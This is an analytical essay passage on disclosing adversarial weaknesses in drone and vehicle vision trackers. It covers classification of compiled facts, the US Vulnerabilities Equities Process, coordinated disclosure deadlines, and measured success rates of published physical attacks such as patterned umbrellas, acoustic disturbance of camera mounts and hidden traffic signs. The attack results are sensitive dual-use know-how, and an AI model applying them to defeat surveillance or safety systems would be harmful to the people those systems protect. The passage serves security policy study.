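- a sales brochure implies that the R-7's camera has a focal length of 3,000 pixels;
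- a magazine article mentions that crews usually fly it at about 100 metres.

A sheet 2 metres wide covers 50 pixels at a distance of 3,000 × 2 / 50 = 120 metres. The opponent can conclude that such a sheet might defeat the R-7 at its usual height, although no author has disclosed anything secret. This is only an estimate, because the army may have changed the tracker and the formula doesn't account for light or viewing angle, but the opponent can use it to decide which experiment to try first.

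None of the three authors could easily have prevented this, since each knew only one of the facts. A military reviewer who knows all three can see that removing the flying height from the article would do more good than censoring the university's paper. This advantage of central review is why American officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts.

The reasoning has no obvious limit, however, because almost any fact might complete somebody's calculation. Courts have been reluctant to question it. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions from an old programme, accepting that apparently innocuous details could help an outsider identify intelligence sources. A researcher refused permission to publish on these grounds can't test the reasoning, because the agency would have to reveal the other facts to explain it.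 But she can reasonably ask which detail causes the problem, so that she can remove it and publish the rest.

SABER's organisation reflects the same concern. Bastian drew two "tear lines" across his diagram of the programme, one for CUI and one for classified material. A tear line marks the point beyond which information may not be shared with the wider group. A contractor might develop a better printing material without handling any secrets, and a vehicle might appear in public photographs, but the fact that the material defeats that vehicle could still be Secret.

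### Keeping a flaw to use against an opponent

The arguments so far concern weaknesses in an army's own vehicles, but a government may also want to hide a weakness in an opponent's vehicles so that it can exploit it. Disclosure would help the opponent repair the flaw. Preserving the attack means telling as few people as possible, which can conflict with protecting the army's own vehicles, since that usually requires telling whoever can fix them.

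Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, defended keeping some software flaws secret in order to use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). In the military case, if a printed sheet stops an enemy drone from finding a convoy, the soldiers in it are safer for as long as the enemy doesn't know why the drone fails.

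SABER could produce attacks for use against adversaries as well as for testing. DARPA told bidders that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope". It also expected the programme's products to go to organisations including US Cyber Command, which conducts offensive operations as well as defending military networks. The programme's stated goal is to assess American vehicles, but a technique that works on several kinds of vehicle would be useful for both testing and attack.

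### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or use it. The procedure's public charter is the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), where "equities" are different agencies' interests in a flaw. It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and it favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

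An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency, which notifies the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the flaw discusses it with the one that found it. The Equities Review Board then decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments including Defense, Homeland Security, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The board seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach one. An agency that disagrees can take the dispute to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders every year until the government discloses the flaw or it becomes public some other way.

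The charter lists four groups of considerations:

1. **Defence.** How widely do people use the product? How likely is it that someone else will find the flaw, and how much damage could they do? Would the maker produce an effective fix, and would users install it?
2. **Operations.** How useful is the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or military action, and is there another way to get the same result?
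3. **Commerce.** What would happen to the government's relations with industry if people learned that it had known?
4. **International relations.** What would happen to its relations with other countries?

An invented enemy drone, the K-3, loses track of any truck with a certain sheet on its roof. If only the K-3 uses its tracker, no American depends on the product and the board has little reason to disclose the weakness. If the Plover uses the same tracker, the weakness also affects American police forces and farmers, which counts in favour of disclosure. But the question about an effective fix may count against it, because a company can patch an ordinary bug but may be unable to cure a learned weakness. The procedure could therefore lead the government to keep learned weaknesses secret more often than ordinary bugs.

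Such a finding might not enter the process at all. The general weakness of trackers is public, so only a more specific weakness could count as unknown. The charter was written with information systems in mind, the kind an intruder attacks through a network, and an army might treat a patterned sheet as camouflage and never submit it.

The charter also has an exception for partner agreements and sensitive operations. If an ally reveals the K-3's weakness on condition that the United States keeps it secret, that promise can prevent disclosure. The agency that received the information then keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it directly to the board's chair, so the full board may never consider the risk to the Plover's owners. The detailed rules are classified, and outsiders can't tell how often agencies use the exception.

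ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, counted 39 flaws disclosed to makers or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the government had reconsidered, so a decision to keep a flaw is not always permanent. The appendix gives the number known to have been patched as "unknown". The number of flaws kept is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether 39 is most of the total or a small part of it.

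### When both sides have the same weakness

A government that keeps quiet about the K-3 may also leave its own drones exposed. Developers in different countries often train models in similar ways and on the same public data, so an attack on one side's model may transfer to the other's. If the sheet also defeats the R-7, the opponent may discover it and use it first. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* raised the general problem that a military that wants to attack an opponent's computer networks also has to defend its own. Earlier research had treated attackers and defenders as separate groups.

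Supporters of keeping the flaw secret reply that knowing about it is an advantage even if both sides' systems have it. The army can test the R-7 in secret, fly it higher, add a thermal camera or have a person confirm each target, while the K-3's operators change nothing. This reply is sound if the army can protect itself without outside help. It is weaker if the army needs a commercial company to retrain the tracker, because the company might then supply the improved version to other customers, possibly including the opponent.

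Using the flaw also tends to reveal it. Swire recalled that after the Allies broke the German Enigma cipher, moving every threatened convoy out of danger might have shown the Germans that someone was reading their messages. A patterned sheet is easier to discover than codebreaking, because the enemy can photograph it, or capture one and test it. An army that covers every truck with sheets may get only a few weeks of protection from them. It could save the sheets for an important operation, but its own drones would remain at risk in the meantime. How long it can safely wait depends mainly on how soon the opponent is likely to find the same flaw.

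The reply also assumes that someone fixes the vulnerabilities in the army's own vehicles. SABER will not fix them. DARPA told bidders it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense", and that making the tested vehicles more robust was outside the programme. The red team will give feedback to the vehicles' developers, who will have to find the money and time to act on it.

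## The case for telling the owner first and publishing later

Keeping an attack secret protects an army's vehicles only if somebody fixes the flaw, and outsiders can't check whether anyone does. Publishing the attack puts pressure on the owner to fix it but may inform the opponent before the fix is ready. In coordinated disclosure, the finder warns the owner privately before publishing, which is meant to keep the pressure on the owner without informing the opponent early.

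*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the practice of telling the owner first back about thirty years in software security. US civilian agencies must now have a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and the American medical regulator requires one from makers of medical devices. A publication deadline matters as much as the private warning, because a maker that can postpone publication indefinitely has little reason to pay for a repair. The coordination centre CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days.

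### An ordinary bug, from report to publication

Suppose a university team finds a memory error in the Plover 2, the civilian drone in the running example. A damaged image file crashes its software.

1. The team sends the maker the software version and a file that causes the crash.
2. An engineer opens the file, sees the crash and confirms the flaw.
3. The team says that it will publish in 90 days.
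4. The engineer corrects a few lines of code, and the maker sends out an update.
5. The team publishes. The flaw gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list of known flaws, and owners can look up whether their version has it.

### The same routine for a printed sheet

Suppose the finding is a printed sheet that makes the Plover's tracker lose a truck. Several companies may share responsibility for the tracker, so the team has to work out whom to tell. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that AI researchers have asked them where to report flaws affecting several developers. Often the only answer was to fill in several different forms. Recipients do not normally pass a report on, so anyone the team forgets may hear nothing until publication.

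Confirmation takes longer because a learned weakness causes failures only some of the time. The Plover lost the truck on 13 of 20 flights. If that reflects the true rate, an engineer who repeats the test once has a 35 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The chance of seeing nothing wrong in three flights is still about 4 per cent (0.35³). The drone also loses some trucks with no sheet in view, so the team needs to report flights with and without the sheet.

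The maker might even deny that the sheet exposes a flaw. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that it is hard to separate an attack from ordinary behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera. If a brightly patterned tarpaulin also confuses the Plover, the maker can call the problem a normal limitation of cameras.

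The fix is the most troublesome step. Retraining can be expensive, as Musser and colleagues note, and may not remove the weakness, so a team that promises to wait for a fix could end up never publishing. If it publishes on day 90 instead, every Plover may still have the weakness, and it is fair to question what the delay achieved.

Telling the maker before publishing gives it time to reduce the harm a flaw can do, even if it cannot remove the flaw. Security specialists call this a mitigation, as distinct from a fix. The Plover's maker could add a software check that makes the drone hover when the box the tracker draws around its target changes implausibly, and could advise police customers to have a person watch the screen. A sensible deadline for a weakness learned in training would allow enough time for such measures, and the team would then publish even though the tracker was still vulnerable.

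The team should also repeat its test shortly before publication. Some developers retrain their models continually, and others adapt a central model separately on many devices, so the weakness may remain in only some versions. A mitigation that works on one version may also fail on another.

### When the flaw is in a weapon

The routine's 90-day deadline does not carry over to flaws in weapons. The team member who knows the height at which the R-7 scout drone stops detecting a truck can report it to the army he advises, but the army may not be able to tell the rest of the team whether it has confirmed the finding, because the answer may be classified. Changing the software and retesting the aircraft could also take far longer than the deadline allows.

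He also can't credibly threaten to publish the height if the army does nothing, so his deadline puts no pressure on it. The army knows that publication would endanger soldiers who had no part in the delay, and that for someone with his access it would probably be a crime.

An inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance and authority over the army can supply some of that pressure by asking after 90 days what the army has done, and asking again later. Outsiders would not learn the answer, but the army would have to give one. The general method is easier to handle, because the team can tell the army and the Plover's maker when its paper on the method will appear, and leave the R-7 out of the paper.

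### Catalogue numbers for learned flaws

Attack researchers have often published without first warning those who built or used the algorithms, a practice in their field that Spring and Householder described as "zero notification". Researchers skipped this warning partly because of academic pressure to publish quickly, and partly because a paper about a general method may leave no obvious person or organization to warn.

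Their thought experiment about CVE numbers was a way to bring the two communities together. The numbers matter in practice because in US government security rules, a "known" flaw usually means one in the national database, which accepts only numbered flaws. Commercial scanning tools also search for numbered flaws. Without a number, a weakness in a tracker may never appear on the list of problems an organisation's security staff have to deal with.

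Assigning a vulnerability number to a learning algorithm worked badly. Spring and Householder applied the usual severity formula, which assumes a reasonable worst case, to the CERT/CC notice about the standard way of training neural networks. Since a network might steer a car, the flaw scored 10 out of 10, but they doubted that the score meant much. Several of CERT/CC's own analysts thought the problem belonged in a list of general weaknesses because the algorithm had no owner and no known fix.

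They then tried numbering individual trained models, taking as their example a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two object detectors. This allowed more specific advice, such as requiring uniforms at a site or switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that works in infrared is harder to make than a printed shirt. But people copy and retrain public models, so someone would have to track many versions derived from each. Researchers might also stop sharing their models if doing so led to a public list of the models' flaws.

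Apple may have set a precedent when it corrected a numbered security flaw in Face ID, its face recognition system. It did so by improving the machine-learning models, but did not say how.

The catalogue suits the Plover much better than the R-7. The 2020 rules that Spring and Householder examined barred catalogue numbers for products that are neither publicly available nor open to licensing. A drone made for a single army would probably not qualify, and the army would be unlikely to want a public entry about it anyway.

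### Judging a flaw by what the maker promised

Cattell and colleagues note that everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. One missed truck therefore proves little, but a reliable way of causing misses is worth reporting. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that the maker states in a document called a model card.

The finder submits inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The maker checks whether this evidence supports the claim, then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the maker rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the maker's confidential data. Once the maker or panel accepts a flaw, the system keeps the examples and periodically reruns them, in case a later version brings the problem back.

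If the maker promises on the Plover's card that the drone will follow vehicles in daylight, the printed sheet exposes a flaw. The maker could avoid this by writing on the card that printed patterns may defeat the tracker. Cattell and colleagues allow such exclusions for known problems that a maker can't or won't solve within a year. This is an obvious loophole, but an honest exclusion still has some value because a police force can learn about the class of weakness before it buys the drone. The proposal also limits the loophole by bringing a use into scope once it becomes common, whatever the maker originally intended.

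The panel is the part most worth copying for military systems. An army that rejects a finding often can't tell the researcher why. A few independent experts with security clearances could hear both sides and examine the secret test data. The researcher would then have a better reason to accept the decision than the army's word.

Cattell and colleagues cite a case where the ordinary deadline worked for an AI model. Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal training data, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can change it for all users at once, but the Plover's maker has to get an update onto thousands of drones.

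### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues addressed the problem of whom to tell by comparing 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only 3 accepted anonymous reports, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. In interviews, people who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted more detail.

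Their tool, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers. It can send one standard report to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases. That would suit the Plover's tracker, because the drone's maker and the company that trained the model could receive the same report on the same day if both joined the system.

The design is a poor fit for the R-7, where every extra recipient could leak the finding. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI companies, universities and coordination centres but no defence ministry or drone maker. The tool lets a reporter write and download a report without sending it to anyone, but nobody should use a web form to write up a finding that may be classified.

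### Where to report a flaw in a military system

The Pentagon has accepted reports of security flaws from the public since 2016, and its Cyber Crime Center runs the programme. The programme first covered public websites, and in 2021 the Pentagon extended it to all its publicly accessible information systems, including industrial control systems and radio-based communications. The Pentagon promises not to start or recommend legal action against finders who follow the rules. Those rules forbid publishing details without its written permission, so a finder who uses this channel gives up the option of publishing once a deadline passes.

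A scout drone does not fit easily into that scope because it is not publicly accessible in the ordinary sense, and the policy does not cover testing patterned sheets on one in flight. Someone who noticed a failure by accident could still report it, and the staff might forward the report, but there is no guarantee that they would. A related programme covers the public-facing systems of defence contractors that volunteer for it, so there may be a clearer way to report a flaw in the website of the R-7's manufacturer than a flaw in the R-7 itself.

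Britain's Ministry of Defence opened a similar channel in December 2020. It invites reports of flaws in the ministry's systems but gives no permission to break the law in finding them. Its rules are better suited to someone who has tested a website than to someone who has seen a drone lose track of a truck. Both ministries can receive a warning about a weapon, but neither policy permits researchers to test one.

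If an opponent flies the same product, American officials who receive the report might also decide, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to keep the flaw secret, even if the finder didn't intend that.

The safest first message from an outsider who knows something about the R-7 names the aircraft, mentions a safety finding and asks for a secure way to send the details. If nobody answers, CERT/CC, which is part of a research institute funded by the Pentagon, may be able to find the right office.

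### Tests by invitation

Armed forces have sometimes let outsiders test weapons or their components under controlled conditions. In 2019, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, the US Air Force gave seven vetted researchers access to a device that collects data from the F-15 fighter's cameras and sensors. They found serious flaws, including some that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix after the same group's earlier tests. Without the 2019 tests, the Air Force might have kept believing that its repairs had worked. This is a good reason to have the researchers who found a flaw test the fix, especially when a model learned the flaw in training, because retraining may achieve less than the owner hopes.

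Hack-A-Sat, a satellite-hacking contest that the Air Force and later the Space Force ran from 2020, was more open. Teams entered an online qualifying round, and only the finalists worked on the main target. In 2023 the five finalists attacked Moonlighter, a small satellite in orbit. The organisers had built it for such exercises, so the contest revealed nothing directly about satellites in military service.

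Both events dealt with conventional software and communications, but the same format could work for attacks on vision models. An army could lend a few vetted teams an R-7 on a closed range, let them try their patterns on it, and agree with them beforehand which general lessons they could publish. The army would still choose the researchers and the questions, so it could avoid the tests it least wanted done.

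### DJI and the $30,000 reward

Coordinated disclosure can also fail because the two sides can't agree on terms. In August 2017 the US Army told its units to stop using drones made by the Chinese company DJI, citing cyber vulnerabilities. Later that month, DJI announced rewards of $100 to $30,000 for reports of flaws, before it had published the programme's full rules.

Kevin Finisterre, an American security researcher, found that DJI developers had left secret keys in public code. The keys gave access to customers' flight logs and identity documents. Some of the logs came from accounts with government or military email addresses. DJI had told him that its bug bounty programme covered its servers, and it offered him the top reward.

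DJI then sent Finisterre a contract. He objected that it would have restricted what he could say in public without properly protecting him from legal action. DJI's lawyers had also raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in a letter to him. He gave up the $30,000 and published his account that November. DJI replied that its terms protected confidential data and gave the company time to fix flaws before anyone published them.

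DJI reasonably wanted time, but a company that needs time can ask the finder to wait until a set date before publishing. The flaw was easy to deal with, since a company can cancel exposed keys and issue new ones. DJI and the finder disagreed over the contract terms on what he could say afterwards and whether DJI could sue him. Such a contract would be even riskier for someone who found a weakness in a trained model, because a promise to stay silent until it was fixed could last indefinitely. A university team that signed one might also lose its exemption from export controls.

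The military users whose logs were exposed had as much at stake as DJI, but a manufacturer's reward programme gave them no role in the negotiation. Anyone reporting a flaw in a product that armies use should ask the maker to warn those customers too, or warn them directly.

### How two drone teams disclosed their attacks

Customs have changed, at least in security research, since Spring and Householder wrote about zero notification. The two recent teams that made commercial drones follow the wrong target or fly too close both told manufacturers before publishing, but they made very different choices about what to publish.

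Xie and colleagues named the three drones on which their umbrella worked and announced a website with code and videos, so owners could see that the finding concerned them. The paper's ethics statement doesn't say when the makers were warned, and it mentions neither a reply nor a fix. Publishing before a fix exists is defensible when there may never be one, but without dates readers can't judge whether the makers had a fair chance to take precautions first.

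Li and colleagues, who disturbed a drone's camera mount with sound, were more cautious. They did not name the product and promised to release full details only after mitigations were available. They published simulation code and tools for measuring a camera mount's behaviour, but say they left out the software and hardware details that would enable a direct attack.

The paper nevertheless includes measurements from the unnamed products and identifies equipment used in the experiments. A specialist who owns one of the products might recognise it from these details. Withholding the names is more useful against an opponent who would otherwise look for armies that fly that model.

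Li and colleagues also argue that hiding the name does not prevent others from reproducing the work, because similar camera mounts may share the weakness. If they are right, the anonymity protects one maker's reputation while customers of every affected maker remain unaware. The paper reports contact only with the vendor of the equipment tested, so other makers may have learned of the problem from the publication. The conference's reviewers asked whether the results depended on specific hardware, which outside readers will find hard to judge without knowing what the hardware was.

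Naming the product is better for the Plover's civilian owners, but an army that flies a modified Plover is better off if the product goes unnamed, provided that somebody warns the army. Neither paper mentions a warning to military customers. A team could combine the two approaches by giving the maker and any known military users a date on which it will name the product.

### Publishing part of a finding

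One way to publish a result without releasing everything is to demonstrate the attack on a stand-in, such as an open tracker from the same family as the Plover's, and give the results on the real drone only to its maker. Other scientists can then repeat the experiment without learning how often the Plover fails. However, a successful attack on a stand-in doesn't prove that any product on sale is vulnerable, and the maker may say that its own version is different.

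Withholding code slows copying, but it may not hide which systems are weak. The team behind the T-shirt pattern released no code and did not specify exactly which trained models it used. Spring and Householder still found enough in the paper to identify two publicly downloadable detectors as vulnerable.

A team can also release its work in stages, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 during 2019. Spring and Householder mention that release as an early attempt at coordinated disclosure in AI. A team researching an attack could publish its method first, and its code after makers had added their checks.

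Withholding attack code can conflict with the rules of scientific conferences. Since 2025, USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences, has expected authors to share code and data by default and to explain any exception in the paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, encourages authors to share code but does not usually require it. These policies exist because referees and readers can't check a result properly without the code and data. Withholding the code also prevents other drone makers from testing their own products against the attack.

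The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the paper by Li and colleagues, has treated 45 to 90 days' notice to makers as normal in its call for papers and reserved longer delays for exceptional cases. A promise to withhold details until a mitigation exists is hard to reconcile with this policy if no good mitigation ever appears.

The conflict is usually manageable. Authors can give referees the full code in confidence, publish a version that runs only in simulation, and share the rest with researchers who identify themselves and explain what they want to test. They also need to check export law before sending code to referees abroad. Authors who withhold something should say what it is and when they will reconsider, so that the exception for safety doesn't become a way to avoid scrutiny.

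### Telling the government first, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) about a finding that had no single owner. While testing unreleased models, the two AI companies had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

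Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company also published a paper on two algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, whose weaknesses were not serious enough for anyone to abandon them. In these cases, it published details when users had no urgent reason to change anything and withheld them when the weakness affected cryptography in current use.

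Withholding the details caused problems. On 2 December the government had urged a faster move to newer cryptography without identifying the weak standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure process "messy and confusing" and described how people speculated in the absence of details. Some feared that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

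The joint statement then added some of the missing information. It said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the new US standards and had nothing to do with Anthropic's published paper. None of this would help an attacker much, so the government and the companies could probably have said it on 2 December. An army or drone maker that issues a partial warning should say from the start which products are safe and what users should do, even if it keeps the attack method secret.

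Withheld findings are also harder to trust because the public can't check them. In this case, two competing companies reported weaknesses they had found separately, which makes the claim easier to believe. If a finding about a drone is secret, an ally's test centre could repeat the trial and confirm the result.

Separate discovery also suggests that others could find the same weaknesses, and the joint statement noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Silence could therefore provide only limited time to respond. The companies planned to use that time to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. An army with a weak tracker may have no such replacement, so it would need to use the time for other precautions.

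## How much a published attack helps an opponent

Whether a team should publish an attack depends heavily on how much it would help an opponent. A paper can do a lot of harm if the attack works as described and the opponent would otherwise have needed years to find it, but it does little if the attack fails on the army's vehicles or the opponent already knows about it. Researchers have tested how well attacks carry over to commercial drones and cars, but have published very little about military vehicles. Evidence on what opponents find for themselves comes mostly from ordinary software and the war in Ukraine.

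### An umbrella against three consumer drones

The most useful public test on drones is by Xie and colleagues. Their patterned umbrella draws a drone closer by shrinking the box that the tracker draws around its target. They judged each trial by how close the drone ended up. Within 9 metres a net gun could catch it, within 6 metres a projector could interfere with its cameras, and anything under half a metre counted as a crash.

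The white-box trials used a custom-built drone. The strongest patterns, made for two trackers, brought the drone within half a metre every time with both, while the simpler patterns never got it that close. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forwards instead of flying it, stopping when the tracker's box was back to its original size. This tests the tracker and the distance rule but leaves out wind and momentum. The trials began between 6 and 12 metres away, so in some of them the drone was already in net-gun range at the start, which makes the half-metre result more meaningful than reaching that range.

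The team then flew three products without knowing how their trackers worked, ten flights each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

The two drones that crashed follow people at about 2 metres by default, so the umbrella only had to bring them a metre and a half closer.

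Only one of the printed patterns worked on the products, and it was not one of the strongest. The team had compared its designs on video, using a score that averages success over many levels of strictness. Against the tracker they were made for, the stronger designs scored 53.6 per cent and the simpler ones 33.9. Against other trackers, the stronger designs scored 4.0 per cent and the simpler ones 13.1. The stronger designs seem to exploit details of one model that other models don't share. So the pattern that scores highest against the model it was designed for may be the least useful to an opponent who has only the paper.

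### What ten flights can show

Six captures in ten flights do not establish a capture rate of 60 per cent. For a success share *p* in *n* flights, one standard way to calculate the range of plausible true rates (the Wilson interval) is

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Six successes in ten give a range of 31 to 83 per cent, and eight in ten give 49 to 94. Even no successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of up to 28 per cent, so the Mini 4 Pro might still crash in one flight out of four.

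An opponent who plans to drive a convoy past a drone would want to know whether the pattern's success rate is closer to 31 or 83 per cent, because only the higher rate is reliable enough to plan around. Narrowing the range to about ten points either side would take roughly 90 flights. The formula accounts only for chance, not for different weather, a different landscape or a drone with newer software.

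### Sound against a camera mount

Li and colleagues report a success rate of 95.5 per cent in physical tests of their sound attack, but in 100 of the 110 trials the drone sat on a stand and its camera fed open-source trackers on a separate computer. The tracker switched to the wrong person or lost its target in 97 of those trials. The other ten used a commercial drone in flight with its own built-in tracker, which switched to the wrong person in six trials and lost the target in two. With only ten trials, the range of plausible success rates for the flying drone is as wide as it was for the umbrella.

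In simulation, across five trackers and two camera mounts, the attack made the tracker switch targets in 75.0 per cent of runs and either switch or lose its target in 93.6 per cent. Without an attack, most of the trackers never failed in calm conditions, but one switched or lost its target in 24 per cent of calm runs and 75 per cent of runs in strong wind. A lost target is therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack than a switch, at least for that tracker.

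An opponent would need much more than the paper. They would first have to measure a camera mount identical to the drone's, then track the positions of the drone and both people during the attack. In the flight trials, the sound came from a device fixed to the drone itself. In bench tests, the attack also worked without contact, using a loudspeaker about ten centimetres from the mount. Li and colleagues think stronger emitters could reach more than 100 metres, but have not demonstrated this. Soldiers watching an army drone pass overhead could do very little with the current method.

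### Thirty attempts against four cars

Cars provide better evidence on whether an attack transfers between systems, because one team has tried the same attacks on several makes. Earlier, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool the camera system of a commercial car, but that result did not show whether the signs would also fool other systems.

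In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took three published attacks that hide traffic signs and tested them on four recent cars from best-selling brands in the United States. They designed each attack on two open models and used stop signs and speed limit signs. After excluding signs that a given car doesn't read, they had 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, and they tested each in three drives.

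Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed on every run. The other two worked on all three runs, both against stop signs on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between academic models. The attack with the best published figure, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, although its inventors had once fooled a car whose make they did not name.

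A combination that failed in all three of its runs could still have a true success rate of up to 56 per cent by the same formula. But there were 84 such failed runs in total, and bad luck can't explain all of them.

Wang and colleagues found that some cars remember signs, which probably makes it harder to hide a sign than to fake one. They showed a sign to a parked car for about a second, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars they tested still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might notice it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 0.9 probability of success at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success. Even with a probability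 of 0.1 at each moment, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

When Wang and colleagues rescored older hiding attacks in this way, some with published success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even with white-box access. A reconnaissance drone that marks parked vehicles on a map would have a similar memory, so it should be harder to hide a truck from it than the literature suggests, and easier to plant a decoy. This does not apply to a moving truck, because its remembered position soon goes out of date.

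### A Jeep filmed from above

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the research institute RAND tested whether printed patches could hide a vehicle from detectors in a military setting. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the three detectors and used a drone to film a Jeep with the patches from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In digital images, the patches cut detections almost to zero. Outdoors, they disturbed the detectors at low heights but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

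The RAND team also calculated that if a patch hid the Jeep in 99 per cent of the frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, the detector would still find the Jeep once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to plot its course.

They concluded that these attacks posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers implied, and that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields. That estimate was for surveillance from very long range, up to 250 kilometres in their example. It is much less reassuring about the small drones that now fly low over battlefields, or about strike drones, which eventually have to come close to their targets. Better cameras also raise the height at which a pattern works, because they show it more clearly. Xie and colleagues found that their umbrella still worked at 20 metres in high-resolution video and might work at 30 or 40.

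### Is the laboratory result an upper limit?

DARPA considers laboratory success rates an upper bound, partly because earlier studies often assume the attacker has the model's parameters without addressing how the attacker would get them.

The car tests support DARPA on average but not in every case. Two attacks always worked on one car, although their published transfer rates were 18.9 and 46.1 per cent. Some products are evidently easier to fool than the academic models, and no one could have predicted from the papers which car would be vulnerable. Most attacks fail on most vehicles, but an army can't assume its own drone is safe, and an opponent can't tell from the same papers whether the attacks would work on it.

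The opponent may also choose a different kind of attack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that breaking into the software around a model is often more practical than computing a deceptive pattern, if the attacker can get onto the system.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

Publishing a working attack helps an opponent little if they were about to find it themselves. No one seems to have measured how often different people independently find the same weakness in machine-learning models. For ordinary software, two well-known estimates from 2017 differ considerably.

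Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 reported flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many a second, independent party had also reported. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 for Chrome, 14 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first. An earlier version of the study had higher figures for the two browsers. Its Chrome count included duplicates generated by Google's own testing software, which the team later removed.

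Lillian Ablon's team at RAND studied a set of flaws that their finders had kept secret. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87 per cent of them after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. If the one-year rate had held, the figure after 14 years would have been about 56 per cent (1 − 0.943¹⁴). The flaws still undiscovered after the first few years are probably harder to find.

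The two teams counted different things. Makers of popular browsers pay for reports, which attracts many people to the same code. Flaws end up in a private stock because they were hard to find or worth keeping. Ablon cautioned about the limits of her team's measurements. Neither team could count flaws that a foreign intelligence service had found and kept secret, so both estimates are probably too low.

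*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) showed how people can use the RAND results to argue both for and against a government keeping a flaw secret. A low rate of rediscovery suggests that secrecy is fairly safe. But if the product is important enough, even a small chance that an enemy has the same flaw may be too great a risk.

### Why the rates may not fit a learned weakness

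*Taking Stock* defines a rediscovery as two parties finding the same flaw, or flaws so similar that the difference doesn't matter in practice. This definition is reasonable for faulty code, but an opponent can fool a tracker without finding the university's pattern. Suppose the university and the opponent each design a sheet that makes the R-7, the army scout drone in the running example, lose track of a truck. The sheets may look nothing alike, and a catalogue would probably list them as separate findings, but the army has the same problem with both. The rediscovery rates for software are therefore probably too low for learned weaknesses.

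However, if the R-7 shares no parts with a product on sale, a specific weakness in it might go unnoticed for longer than a flaw in a browser would. Thousands of people looked for flaws in Chrome, which anyone could install in a minute, but an opponent can't download the R-7.

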